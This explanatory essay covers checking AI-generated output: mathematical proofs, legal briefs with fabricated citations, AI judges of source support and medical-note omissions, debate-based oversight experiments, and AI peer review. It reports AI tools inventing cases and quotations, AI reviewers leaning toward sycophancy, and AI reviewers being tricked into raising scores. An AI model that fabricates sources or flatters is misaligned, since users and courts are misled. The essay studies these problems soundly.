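One argument for human reading is that people who release AI-generated solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift a lot of work onto the research community. The mathematician Henry Cohn gives this warning in "The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics", a September 2026 post cited by Nie and colleagues. First Proof needed 30 referees to check 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. At that rate, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would need about 555 referees.

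Nie and colleagues reply that AI checkers should filter the candidate proofs first, while experts still make the final judgement. That would reduce the burden, but someone still has to read the proofs that pass. Cohn's complaint is partly about who should do that reading. An organisation that releases hundreds of proofs could itself pay for the filtering and the expert reading before asking anyone else to look.

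The other argument is that mathematicians read proofs to understand why a result is true, as well as to find out whether it is. For example, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zurich, who posed the coin problem, consider their main contribution to be a link between the problem and a conjecture from the 1980s about sums of numbers. Known results on that conjecture settle the coin problem for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil settled it for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of fractions that seems to be new. Its main tool was a special case of the same conjecture, but it didn't identify the connection. The referees judged the mathematics correct and novel, as a perfect checker would have. It took someone who knew the conjecture to see that the solution was just short of a much more general result.

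Referees made similar comments about proofs with no mathematical faults. One said ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a problem about lattices followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Another found the UCLA harness's solution to the same problem quite difficult to check line by line because its technical arguments were so entangled and unmotivated.

Unclear writing is a weakness of present AI systems that may well disappear. Plenty of human proofs are also hard to follow, and the First Proof reports give some support to the idea that AI systems could learn to write better ones. Referees thought ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to one problem was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human solution. On the problem about randomly driven equations, ProofCouncil found a new argument that impressed the referees and proved a stronger intermediate result than the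 human authors had.

Better writing would make proofs easier to understand, but however reliable the checker is, some mathematicians would still have to study a proof to learn why the theorem is true. They wouldn't have to study every proof, or do so before the result is accepted. If they could trust the checker, they could stop looking for errors and spend their time on the proofs they expect to learn from.

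## Arguments that rest on documents

Several AI-written proofs failed because they cited theorems that don't appear in the papers they named. Almost every sentence in a legal brief or medical summary carries the same risk, because it relies on some document. Lawyers and judges have often skipped checking the sources, though simple software can do part of that work. AI checkers are fairly good at spotting claims that a source doesn't support, but they also reject many that it does. They are much worse at noticing what the author left out.

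### Four checks on one legal brief

Suppose a landlord accepts late rent from a tenant for two years and then sues to evict her for paying late. Her lawyer argues that the landlord had to warn her first and never did. The brief quotes a case called Harper v. Dale: "A landlord who has regularly accepted late rent must give notice before insisting on punctual payment."

The brief could go wrong in four ways:

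- The source may not exist. If no court ever decided Harper v. Dale, the rule could still be good law. The quoted sentence would also support the argument perfectly, so someone who reads only the brief will notice nothing odd.
- The source may not contain the passage. Harper v. Dale could be a real case that established this rule, while the sentence in quotation marks is a chatbot's paraphrase.
- The passage may not support the claim. The sentence could come from a paragraph in which the judge summarises the tenant's argument before rejecting it.
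- The lawyer may have left out something that would change the conclusion. The case could say exactly what he claims, while the lease contains a clause under which accepting late rent never changes the tenant's obligations.

The first two checks are mechanical. A program with a complete database of cases can look up the name and number and then search the judgment for the quoted words, without needing a language model. A person still has to look at the failures, because some will be typing errors or unpublished cases. The third check requires somebody to understand the passage in its context. The fourth also requires them to read the rest of the file and know what would matter.

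*Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that a New York federal court drew a similar line in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*. The court counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case wasn't at the cited location and was irrelevant to the point. It treated wrong page numbers and misdescribed holdings separately. The lawyer had said that she checked citations by hand, but the court replied that a manual check would have exposed each fake instantly.

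### Invented cases that lawyers and judges passed

The problem became widely known in 2023, when lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed an AI-generated brief with seven nonexistent cases, according to a later order by the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has since documented more than 1,600 incidents worldwide, according to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations*. His count includes only errors that someone caught, so it can't show what share goes undetected.

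Sometimes the opposing side catches fabricated citations. In the trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, opposing counsel found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations, according to the New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage*. The lawyer who filed them told the court that he had cross-checked citations partly with a research service that had some AI functions. His account doesn't make clear whether he used it to check that the cases existed.

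Opposing lawyers can also miss invented cases. *Torres Campos v. Munoz* began as a dispute between a divorced couple over visits to their dog. The ex-wife's lawyer cited two cases that didn't exist. The ex-husband's lawyer didn't point this out, and then included the invented cases in the formal order he drafted, which the court approved. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026), he noticed only during the appeal, and the appeals court held that he had objected too late. The ex-wife's lawyer insisted that the cases were genuine and supplied further details of both.

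In Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted and that cited at least one invented case. CBS News reports that the appeals court found the error and called the trial court's failure to find it "regrettable".

A judge's own staff can also introduce errors. In July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes. His order named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case, attributed phrases to the law that it doesn't contain, and cited declarations by four people who don't appear in the record. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the state's lawyers flagged the errors within two days. Wingate later explained that a clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft that skipped the usual review. His corrected order still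 cited a nonexistent case. The news outlet Mississippi Today questioned that citation the same month, and the appeals court moved the case to another judge in October 2026.

People often fix only the errors that someone has pointed out. According to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, a lawyer in *Lacey v. State Farm* used three AI products, two of them made for legal research, to outline a brief in 2025. Colleagues at two law firms copied the outline's invented citations into the brief without checking them. A special master, appointed by the court to handle part of the case, flagged two problems. The lawyers removed those and filed a new version that still contained six AI errors.

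Most of these cases are failures of human review, and they reveal little about what an AI checker would have caught. But they show that a lawyer's or judge's signature is weak evidence that anyone opened the sources.

#### Real cases that don't support the claim

The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order disciplining two immigration lawyers, shows what happens when people fix the first problem and ignore the third. The lawyers' opening brief cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The government's lawyers didn't flag them in their reply. One of the immigration lawyers discovered the errors while preparing for oral argument, and the two told the court that they had mistyped the names of two real cases, Udo v. Garland and Lai v. Holder.

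The judges read both. The brief had cited "Eduardo" to show that reports on conditions in a country can corroborate an asylum seeker's fear of persecution. Udo mentions such reports once, to say that those in an earlier case had little value as evidence. Lai doesn't discuss the point the lawyers cited it for. A program that checked only whether the cases existed would have rejected the original brief and accepted the correction.

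Unlicensed law graduates had written the briefs, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases cited in them. The court suspended both lawyers for six months, largely because they had kept denying that AI was involved. Their clients won anyway. A claim left unsupported by a bad citation may still be true.

The judges expect misdescribed cases to be more dangerous than invented ones because they are harder to notice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ninth Circuit on AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes the part of the order that cites a test of two legal research tools on queries from 2024. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17 and 33 per cent of the queries. A common mistake was presenting an argument that the court had rejected as the court's own ruling, as in the third version of Harper v. Dale. These rates are probably out of date because the tools have changed since 2024, but this type of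 error is still worth testing for.

### AI judges of source support

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI judges on the third check, whether a source supports the claim that cites it. They prepared a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and planted errors in many of its claims. One altered claim is that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a function, is a finite sum. The claim cites a calculus textbook that defines the series as an infinite sum. The link works and the page is on topic, so a judge can only find the error by comparing the two statements. Across the 624 pairs of claims and sources, 98.4 per cent of the links worked, but only 18.4 per cent of the sources supported the claim.

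Together, the judges rejected about 86 per cent of the most subtly altered claims, such as half-truths, and nearly all of the claims that were the opposite of the truth. But they also rejected many claims that the source supported, from 18 per cent of them for GPT-5.4-mini to 47 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. Paying more didn't clearly help, since the eight judges' prices differed by a factor of up to 49 but their overall scores on factual support were statistically indistinguishable.

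Suppose a brief has 100 citations and misdescribes five of the cases. An AI checker that catches 90 per cent of misdescriptions and wrongly rejects 18 per cent of sound citations would flag about 22. A lawyer could read only those instead of all 100, and about one in five of them would be misdescribed. If the checker wrongly rejected 47 per cent of sound citations, the lawyer would have to read about half the citations. Either way, the checker would miss an average of one misdescribed case in every two briefs.

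The answer key has its own weaknesses. Six AI judges proposed the labels, and a human then reviewed them. Seeing the AI verdicts first might have influenced the reviewer, and two of the judges under test had helped to propose labels. Where the six disagreed about factual support, each matched the reviewer's final label only 43 to 67 per cent of the time. Careful people might also disagree on some of these cases.

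#### Strict and lenient judges

AI checkers differ in how much support they require for a claim. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated checkers on the same AI-written answers. The most lenient found about 3 per cent of the citations unsupported, and the strictest about 18 per cent. Most of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting citations that were fine. On 208 examples labelled by people, GPT-4o, by now an old model, caught 92 per cent of the unsupported claims but accepted only 46 per cent of the supported ones. A small specialised model accepted 90 per cent of the supported claims but caught only 54 per cent of the unsupported ones.

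The checkers also flagged different citations. Goo and colleagues measured their agreement on what to flag at 0.27 to 0.30. If two checkers flagged ten citations each, only about three citations would be on both lists. A report that "3 per cent of citations are unsupported" is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the checker and its error rates.

Goo and colleagues suggest a way to choose how strict to be. Someone first collects n citations that people have confirmed to be unsupported. The checker gives each one a score for how probable it is that the source supports the claim, and the user sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share α of unsupported citations, the user sets the threshold at position k in that list:

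k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 known bad citations and a target of catching 90 per cent, k is 90, so the user flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest score on the list. A new bad citation is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among the 99, so the chance of catching it is at least 90 per cent.

This works only if the new errors are like the old ones. Subtler misdescriptions would get higher scores and be missed more often, so a law firm couldn't rely on a threshold set with biology papers. The method also doesn't limit false alarms, so a poor checker might reach its 90 per cent by flagging almost everything.

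Such checking may increase as AI systems do longer research. Leung and colleagues cite *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which found that the factual support behind AI research reports fell by about 42 per cent as the systems went from 2 tool calls, such as searches, to 150.

### What a summary leaves out

In AI-written medical notes, omissions are much more common than hallucinations. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. The clinicians found 1,712 omissions and 191 hallucinations, or about nine omissions for every hallucination. The reported omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate (3.45 per cent against 1.47 per cent) because omissions are counted as a share of the 49,590 sentences in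 the transcripts, and hallucinations as a share of the 12,999 sentences in the notes.

Of the hallucinations, 44 per cent were classed as major, compared with 17 per cent of the omissions. But omissions were so much more common that there were still more than three major omissions for every major hallucination. Other systems may hallucinate far more often. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, gives a range of 1.47 to 61.6 per cent for hallucination rates in medical summaries.

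#### Why AI judges overlook omissions

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether AI judges notice omissions. They prepared notes that included every fact on a list drawn from the consultation, then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. Eight versions of an AI judge read each note alongside the transcript. The researchers then counted how often the flawed copy scored lower than the original, with ties counting as half. A judge that guessed would get 50 per cent.

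When telling an intact note from its flawed twin, the eight versions were right 79 to 94 per cent of the time for added or altered facts, and 50 to 63 per cent for omissions. Results were worse when the judge saw one note without its twin, as it would in practice. The version that was best at telling the twins apart flagged 8.3 per cent of the notes with omissions and 6.5 per cent of the intact ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling the judge to check for completeness, or asking it eight times, didn't make it usable.

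Fox and colleagues suggest that the judges fail because a missing fact leaves nothing in the note to examine. The remedy that helped was to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One method did this in separate steps. It caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the intact notes. Another did it in one prompt, and it caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent.

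If 30 of 100 notes have a serious omission, the single prompt would flag about 15 notes, about 11 of them correctly, and pass the other 19 flawed notes. So a doctor should take a flag seriously but learns little from a pass. Both methods failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for instance when a finding was missing from the examination section but the conclusion still relied on it.

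These figures may understate what AI judges can do, because the eight versions had to answer briefly, without the extended reasoning that current models can use. A Gemini model that the researchers tried on one of the designs caught about 20 per cent of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged at most 3.6 per cent of the intact notes. The researchers' company also runs AI judges of this kind, so an independent repeat would be useful.

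People also miss many omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, about the same share as for other errors. The AI methods were tested on different tasks, so this doesn't show that the best of them now match doctors. Fox and colleagues also compared 98 reference notes from two public collections with the transcripts and found at least one significant discrepancy in every note. They break down the discrepancies for one of the collections, where missing facts were the most common kind.

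#### Longer records

Models can find one odd sentence in a very long text but struggle to notice what is missing from a much shorter one. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. Models that were very good at spotting insertions scored 56.9 per cent lower on deletions on average, according to Fox and colleagues. The texts averaged only about 5,000 tokens, or a few thousand words. A hospital record or a court file can be many times longer, and the person checking a summary of it has no complete copy to compare with the summary.

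Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026) tried to solve this for hospital records in *OmitEHR*. They trained a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use, to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would include. Their method flags any such sentence that an AI summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed the flags for 25 hospital admissions without knowing which method had produced them. The meaningful omissions that at least one clinician confirmed averaged 5.6 per summary, against 3.3 for a method that relied on a general language model.

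Nobody knows how many omissions these summaries contained, so the result doesn't give a catch rate. It does show that the general model missed many that another checker could find. A detector trained this way is also likely to miss whatever clinicians habitually overlook.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Someone who can't read the whole record could listen to two people who have read it argue for different conclusions, as in court. In 2023 and 2024, researchers tested whether this method could help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the basic experiment, a judge answers a question about a story they can't see. Two debaters who can read the story argue for different answers, one right and one wrong, and may show the judge short quotations.

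In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate, and 74 per cent of the time after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the right answer in half the cases. About half of the errors with a single adviser occurred because the adviser withheld the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the passage that the other side left out.

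Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. A program marked each quotation that matched the story word for word, so the judge didn't have to trust the debaters to quote accurately. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time and AI judges 76 per cent. With neither the story nor a debate, they scored 60 and 48 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers.

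In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and added tasks such as mathematics and coding. Debate again helped when the judge couldn't see the text. When the judge had all the information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

The likely reason is that a verified quotation shows the judge part of the hidden text. A judge with a mathematics problem already has the whole problem, so debaters can add only arguments. Much of the gain in the story experiments may therefore have come from the judge seeing parts of the story. The researchers hid the text to imitate a gap in expertise, but an AI checker today can usually read the document itself. Researchers would have to compare debate with a judge who also has the document to show that debate improves document checking.

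Later work gave debate some further support. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that AI judges answered questions about texts they could not see more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win debates through self-play. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy. The texts were fairly short, though, and a dishonest debater has more places to hide a flaw in a long argument.

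An opponent also has to check the cited sources. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the government's lawyers did not point out two invented cases, though they had every reason to.

### Which of the four checks to delegate

Software can now look up sources and search them for quotations. With a complete database, a program avoids the lapses people make when they are tired or assume that a colleague has already looked. The program should consult the database itself, because a chatbot that answers from memory can invent confirmation that a case exists as easily as it can invent the case. A person then needs to read only the sources and quotations that failed the check.

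For the third check, AI judges are already useful for a first reading, but nobody has shown that they can replace a competent reader. The test by Leung and colleagues didn't compare them with human reviewers, and false-rejection rates of 18 to 47 per cent are high. A sensible lawyer would look at every flag and read the few sources on which the case depends, whether or not the AI judge flagged them. The Ninth Circuit goes further and tells lawyers to read everything they cite. Its rules apply when a lawyer signs and files a brief, however the lawyer prepared it, so the lawyer would remain responsible even with a better checker.

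People still have to do most of the searching for omissions, with AI help. A model can show which facts in a file the summary leaves out, but it can't do this for a document it wasn't given. In the eviction case, somebody has to think to ask for the lease.

The reader must then decide which omissions matter, because a note that included every fact from a consultation would be useless as a summary. Fox and colleagues found that two leading models barely agreed on how important each fact was, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Written instructions on what counts as critical raised agreement between two models to 0.66. So people can do part of this work once, by writing down what matters for a given kind of document.

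Such instructions might require the checker to report any clause about late payment, but they wouldn't settle how the clause affects the tenant's case. Some courts have held that a landlord who ignores such a clause for long enough loses the right to rely on it. The judge has to decide whether two years of late rent is long enough.

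## Scientific papers: finding errors and judging worth

A referee for a scientific journal has to find a paper's errors and judge whether its findings are worth publishing. Suppose researchers report that a new sleeping pill gives people four more minutes of sleep a night. If they gave the pill to everyone who came in on a Monday and a placebo to everyone who came in on a Tuesday, they broke a written rule that patients must be assigned at random, and any trained reader can confirm it. But no rule determines whether four more minutes of sleep matter enough to publish this paper instead of another.

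In tests on medical papers, AI checkers now find far more errors of the first kind than journal reviewers did, though somebody still has to separate the real errors from the false alarms. The evidence that AI can judge a paper's worth is much weaker. Editors seem to prefer AI reviews to human ones, but this doesn't show that AI can tell which papers are important.

### Errors planted in medical papers

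The most striking result for AI checkers is still the planted-error test by Ruslan Rust's team. The best model found 96 per cent of the errors, while reviewers in a 2008 study, who had not been asked to list every error, found 27 per cent. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of the reviewers in what seems to be the same 2008 study found one error or none. They may have stopped at the first fatal error, or they may have been careless.

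Other models also did well. The Russian science magazine N + 1 (2026) reports that the 15 models found between 53 and 99 per cent of the errors. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, found 66 to 89 per cent, according to Geekweek. A journal could run one of these on its own computers to avoid sending unpublished manuscripts to an AI company.

Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the test by comparing each review with a fixed list of errors. The top-scoring model, Opus 5.5, is also Anthropic's, but the fixed list leaves little room for favouritism because the markers only had to check whether a review mentioned each error, such as the faulty randomisation. A lenient marker might still give credit for a vague complaint about randomisation, so it would be worth having a person re-mark a sample.

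The models reported faults in 14 to 29 per cent of unaltered papers, most often that the results didn't sufficiently support the conclusions. Whether that is a false alarm is partly a matter of opinion. If the sleeping-pill paper ended by recommending the pill to everyone with insomnia, one editor would call that overreach and another normal optimism. Either could decide quickly by comparing the conclusion with the results.

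Two tests of older models gave much worse results. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested how well models could check trial reports against CONSORT, a standard list of what such reports should contain. The models could confirm that an item was reported well, but they couldn't reliably detect omissions or flaws in the method. AI judges had similar trouble with omissions in medical notes, though here the models had a checklist of what to look for.

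The other test used natural errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes 83 published papers with 91 errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. No model found more than about 21 per cent of them. These papers had all been published, so the original reviewers had either missed the errors or failed to get them fixed. A checker that finds a fifth of the serious errors that get past peer review could be very useful, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms. Only repeating the test with current models could show how much of the gap between 21 and 96 per cent comes from better models and how much from easier errors.

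### Errors in material that experts had already vetted

AI has also found many errors in mathematics problems that experts had written and vetted. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of hard problems with definite answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later Epoch AI published a corrected set, having revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. So at least 42 per cent had contained errors, and the review may have missed others.

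Stump and colleagues had a similar experience with their collection of 100 research-level questions. An AI review flagged 16 possible mathematical issues, and the mathematicians who had written the questions then made 12 revisions, mostly minor, and dropped three questions. But the review missed at least four wrong answers, which were found in later rounds as models attempted the questions. The mathematicians changed three of these to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given and corrected the fourth to an answer that differed from the model's.

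It can therefore help to have a model solve a problem from scratch as well as review somebody else's solution, since a reviewer may repeat the author's mistake. If the model's answer differs from the author's, at least one is wrong, and the author knows where to look. As the fourth case shows, this can expose an error even when the model is wrong too.

The same method recently exposed errors in chemistry by accident. Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, was using an AI model to predict boiling points, and some of its predictions disagreed with a reference database that goes back more than 75 years. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, he first assumed the model was wrong, then checked the original literature and found that the error was in the database.

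For experimental papers, the equivalent is to run the experiment again. Researchers at SAI Labs had AI agents try this on 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Inc. Russia reports that, of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than 40 per cent of the claims in only 34, and more than 80 per cent in only eight. An agent can fail to reproduce a correct claim because the data isn't public, because the experiment needs more computing power than the agent has, or because the agent made a mistake. Someone would have to look into each failure before calling it an error in the paper.

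### How many of the reported errors are real

An AI system can now search thousands of published papers for mistakes, so the bottleneck becomes the people who have to confirm them. *To Err Is Human*, which used a checker built on GPT-5 to survey AI papers, reports an average of 3.8 objective mistakes per NeurIPS conference paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. It counted mistakes such as wrong formulas and miscalculated figures, and did not assess novelty or importance. The rise is probably more trustworthy than either average, since the checker's false alarms would inflate both. But if papers have grown longer, that alone may explain some of the rise.

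The Black Spatula Project is a volunteer effort that uses AI to find errors in published research. lennxa, in *ai checks papers for errors*, quotes a press report in which a project member says that the system is wrong about an error around 10 per cent of the time. An expert in the subject has to confirm each alleged error, and the project's founder says that finding those experts is the hardest part. Analysing a paper costs between 15 cents and a few dollars. If a checker reported six errors in a paper and an expert needed a quarter of an hour for each, the expert's hour and a half would cost far more than the AI analysis.

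A checker can reduce this burden by reporting only the errors it is most sure of, but it will then report fewer real ones. The team behind Kim and colleagues' study of AI reviewers has compared three public review tools on 78 papers, and its project page at CMU, Carnegie Mellon University, gives the average number of points each tool raised per paper and the share that were good. The last two columns follow from those figures:

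| Tool | Points per paper | Share that were good | Good points per paper | Bad points per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The third tool made the most good points, but they were a smaller share of its total than for any other tool. An editor with fifty papers to review would want the first tool, while an author looking for every weakness before submitting might choose the third and accept eight bad points. The team built both the first tool and the benchmark, so somebody else should repeat the comparison.

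Authors may be the best people to receive AI error reports, because they can usually tell a false alarm from a real mistake faster than an outsider can. In a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, 35 per cent said Google's Paper Assistant Tool had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31 per cent said its feedback had led them to run more experiments before submitting. These results are self-reported, and nobody counted the errors the tool missed. But a journal still reviews the paper itself, so a missed error leaves the journal no worse off unless its referees read less carefully because they assume the tool has found everything.

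### Why editors' preference for AI reviews doesn't settle the matter

A good review also explains what is weak about an argument and how to improve it, and AI may now do this better than well-paid specialists. In the Harvard comparison, both the AI judge and the former editors preferred Claude's reviews to those from rapidPeer, the service that pays academics to help others improve their drafts. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports that 88 per cent of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated their human review as high or very high quality.

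The political scientist Musgrave objected in his newsletter that the judges hadn't seen the papers, so they may have preferred the AI reviews for their form rather than their scholarship. King and Worthington have since answered much of this. When they gave the AI judge the full manuscripts, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. This check is better evidence than any preference, because an incorrect claim in a review can lead an author to change something that was right.

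The editors' verdicts are harder to generalise from. Their 87 per cent preference for the AI reviews is 26 of 30 judgements on ten pairs of reviews. Only four judgements went the other way, so a majority of the editors must have preferred the AI review in at least eight of the ten pairs. If the two kinds of review were equally good, a result this one-sided would still occur about 5 per cent of the time. The editors probably prefer the AI reviews, but ten pairs are too few to show how strong the preference is or whether it holds in every field.

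The experiment also provides very little evidence about judging worth, because the human reviewers weren't trying to judge it. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a specific standard, which is what a journal's editor needs a referee to assess. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers, which is rapidPeer's purpose.

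Other comparisons are less favourable to AI. King and Worthington cite a 2026 study of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. When Kim and colleagues judged full reviews rather than single criticisms, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6 per cent of papers. This impressive result puts the model close to level with each paper's best reviewer, but not clearly ahead.

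How people use AI probably matters as much as which model they use. King and Worthington ran Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting with detailed instructions, whereas a hurried referee may just paste a paper into a chatbot. The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, used detection software to estimate that more than 30 per cent of its reviews involve some AI. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that these reviews are harder to read and say more about theory and less about data, which makes them harder for authors and editors to act on. AI may not be the only cause, because the referees who use it may already have been less careful.

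### Judging novelty and importance

Rust, who says he won't review another paper without AI, thinks people should concentrate on a paper's novelty and wider context. The limited evidence available suggests that AI is weaker there. In Stanford HAI's *AI's growing role as scientific peer reviewer*, an interviewee says AI is best at finding inconsistencies that anyone can check, such as a number in a table that doesn't match the text. The interviewee considers it weaker on novelty and significance, where its assessments can border on sycophancy. According to an AI-written summary on PulseAugur, Kim and colleagues' study found similar weaknesses, with AI reviewers lacking specialised knowledge and being too critical of minor points. A reviewer who can't tell a minor fault from a major one will also have trouble deciding whether a paper should be published despite its faults.

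*Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* compares a model's evaluations with those of paid experts. The model found many of the same problems with methods and interpretation, but it gave more generous ratings and stated them with more confidence. An editor could therefore get a sound list of weaknesses and a misleading score from the model. Subtracting a few points from every score would correct the generosity on average, but the ranking would still be wrong if the model is more generous to some kinds of paper than to others.

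AI reviewers also disagree with one another. *Research Analysis*, by sanand0, compared the scores that three AI reviewers gave to the same AI-written papers on a six-point scale. The reviewers' averages were 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2, and for 49 per cent of the papers the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart. Some reviewers were more generous overall, but their averages differed by at most 1.9 points, so they must also have disagreed about particular papers. Human reviewers often disagree too, as the two NeurIPS experiments with separate committees showed.

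With so much disagreement on both sides, it isn't clear what standard an AI judge of importance should have to meet. How much other researchers build on a paper is an imperfect measure, because they also build on papers that are fashionable or come from a famous laboratory, and a paper that journals rejected has fewer chances to influence later work. This measure also takes years to collect, and testing AI on old papers doesn't solve that problem, because the later literature in a model's training data shows which ones became famous. A fair test would have AI and human reviewers make predictions about new papers now and score them in five or ten years. By then the models would be long out of date, so the results would mainly be useful for judging the human predictions.

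Part of judging novelty is checking whether anyone has done the same work before, and that part is easier to delegate. An AI system can read far more papers than a referee can to find out whether a particular sleeping pill has already been tested. It is much harder to judge whether a result that nobody has published before is a new idea or only a small variation on an old one.

### One standard for every journal

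The critics mainly worry that AI reviewers would favour conventional work. Cornel Nesseler of the University of Stavanger predicts "ordinary, uncontroversial research" in the title of a Times Higher Education article. According to Times Higher Education, King and Worthington warn that AI tends towards orthodox and majority views, so AI reviewing could push individual papers and science as a whole towards the same arguments and conclusions.

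Human referees are often conventional too, but in different ways. Suppose an unorthodox paper has a one in five chance of acceptance at any journal, because most referees dislike its approach. If the author tries five journals whose referees judge independently, the chance of at least one acceptance is 67 per cent. If all five journals use the same model with similar instructions, the first rejection more or less predicts the other four, and the chance stays close to 20 per cent. Even an AI reviewer as fair as the average referee could therefore make unusual work much harder to publish. The AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers it sent for full review. Those papers kept their human referees, but a conference that relied on the AI review alone would be judging every paper by one standard.

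Journals could reduce this problem by using different models and different instructions. King and Worthington propose that each journal publish an official prompt. Authors would submit their paper with the AI review this prompt produces and their reply to that review. The editor would then decide with the help of a second AI review, produced by a private prompt, and a human review only if necessary. Without the private prompt, authors could revise a paper until the official prompt produced a glowing review, even if the paper hadn't improved. Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* reports that people can already trick AI reviewers into raising a paper's score.

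Somebody still has to write the prompts, and Musgrave warns that these would lock in whatever views dominated the discipline when AI was introduced. The danger seems real, though people can read, object to and change a written prompt more easily than a referee's unwritten preferences. That helps only if the researchers whose work the prompt disfavours have a say in changing it. King himself asks, "should OpenAI and Anthropic be deciding what's good science?" Even a carefully written prompt leaves much of the judgement to the model, which has to decide what counts as important when it is told to "reward important work".

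In an essay for Times Higher Education, Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath argues that a peer does more than detect errors, and that only a peer can decide whether a work belongs in the field's shared conversation. He argues this partly because AI systems don't understand or care about what they read. That would matter less if their judgements turned out to be good. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on how good they are. An author who thinks a decision is wrong can argue with the editor who made it, but if the editor only passed on a model's score, it isn't clear who has to answer for it.

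Under King and Worthington's proposal, an editor still makes the decision. Whether this would work depends on how much of the paper the editor reads. At a sleep journal, for example, the AI reviewer could reliably flag that researchers had assigned patients to groups by the day of the week. If the patients had been assigned properly, the editor would still have to decide whether four extra minutes of sleep were worth reporting to readers, and explain that decision to the researchers whose paper was rejected.

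## Code changes and written rules

Software developers have an advantage over journal editors because a computer can run the work under review. If a web shop adds discount codes, for example, a developer can write a test, a short program that applies a 10 per cent code to a $50 order and checks that the total is $45. The test fails if the total is wrong, even if a reviewer thought the code was correct.

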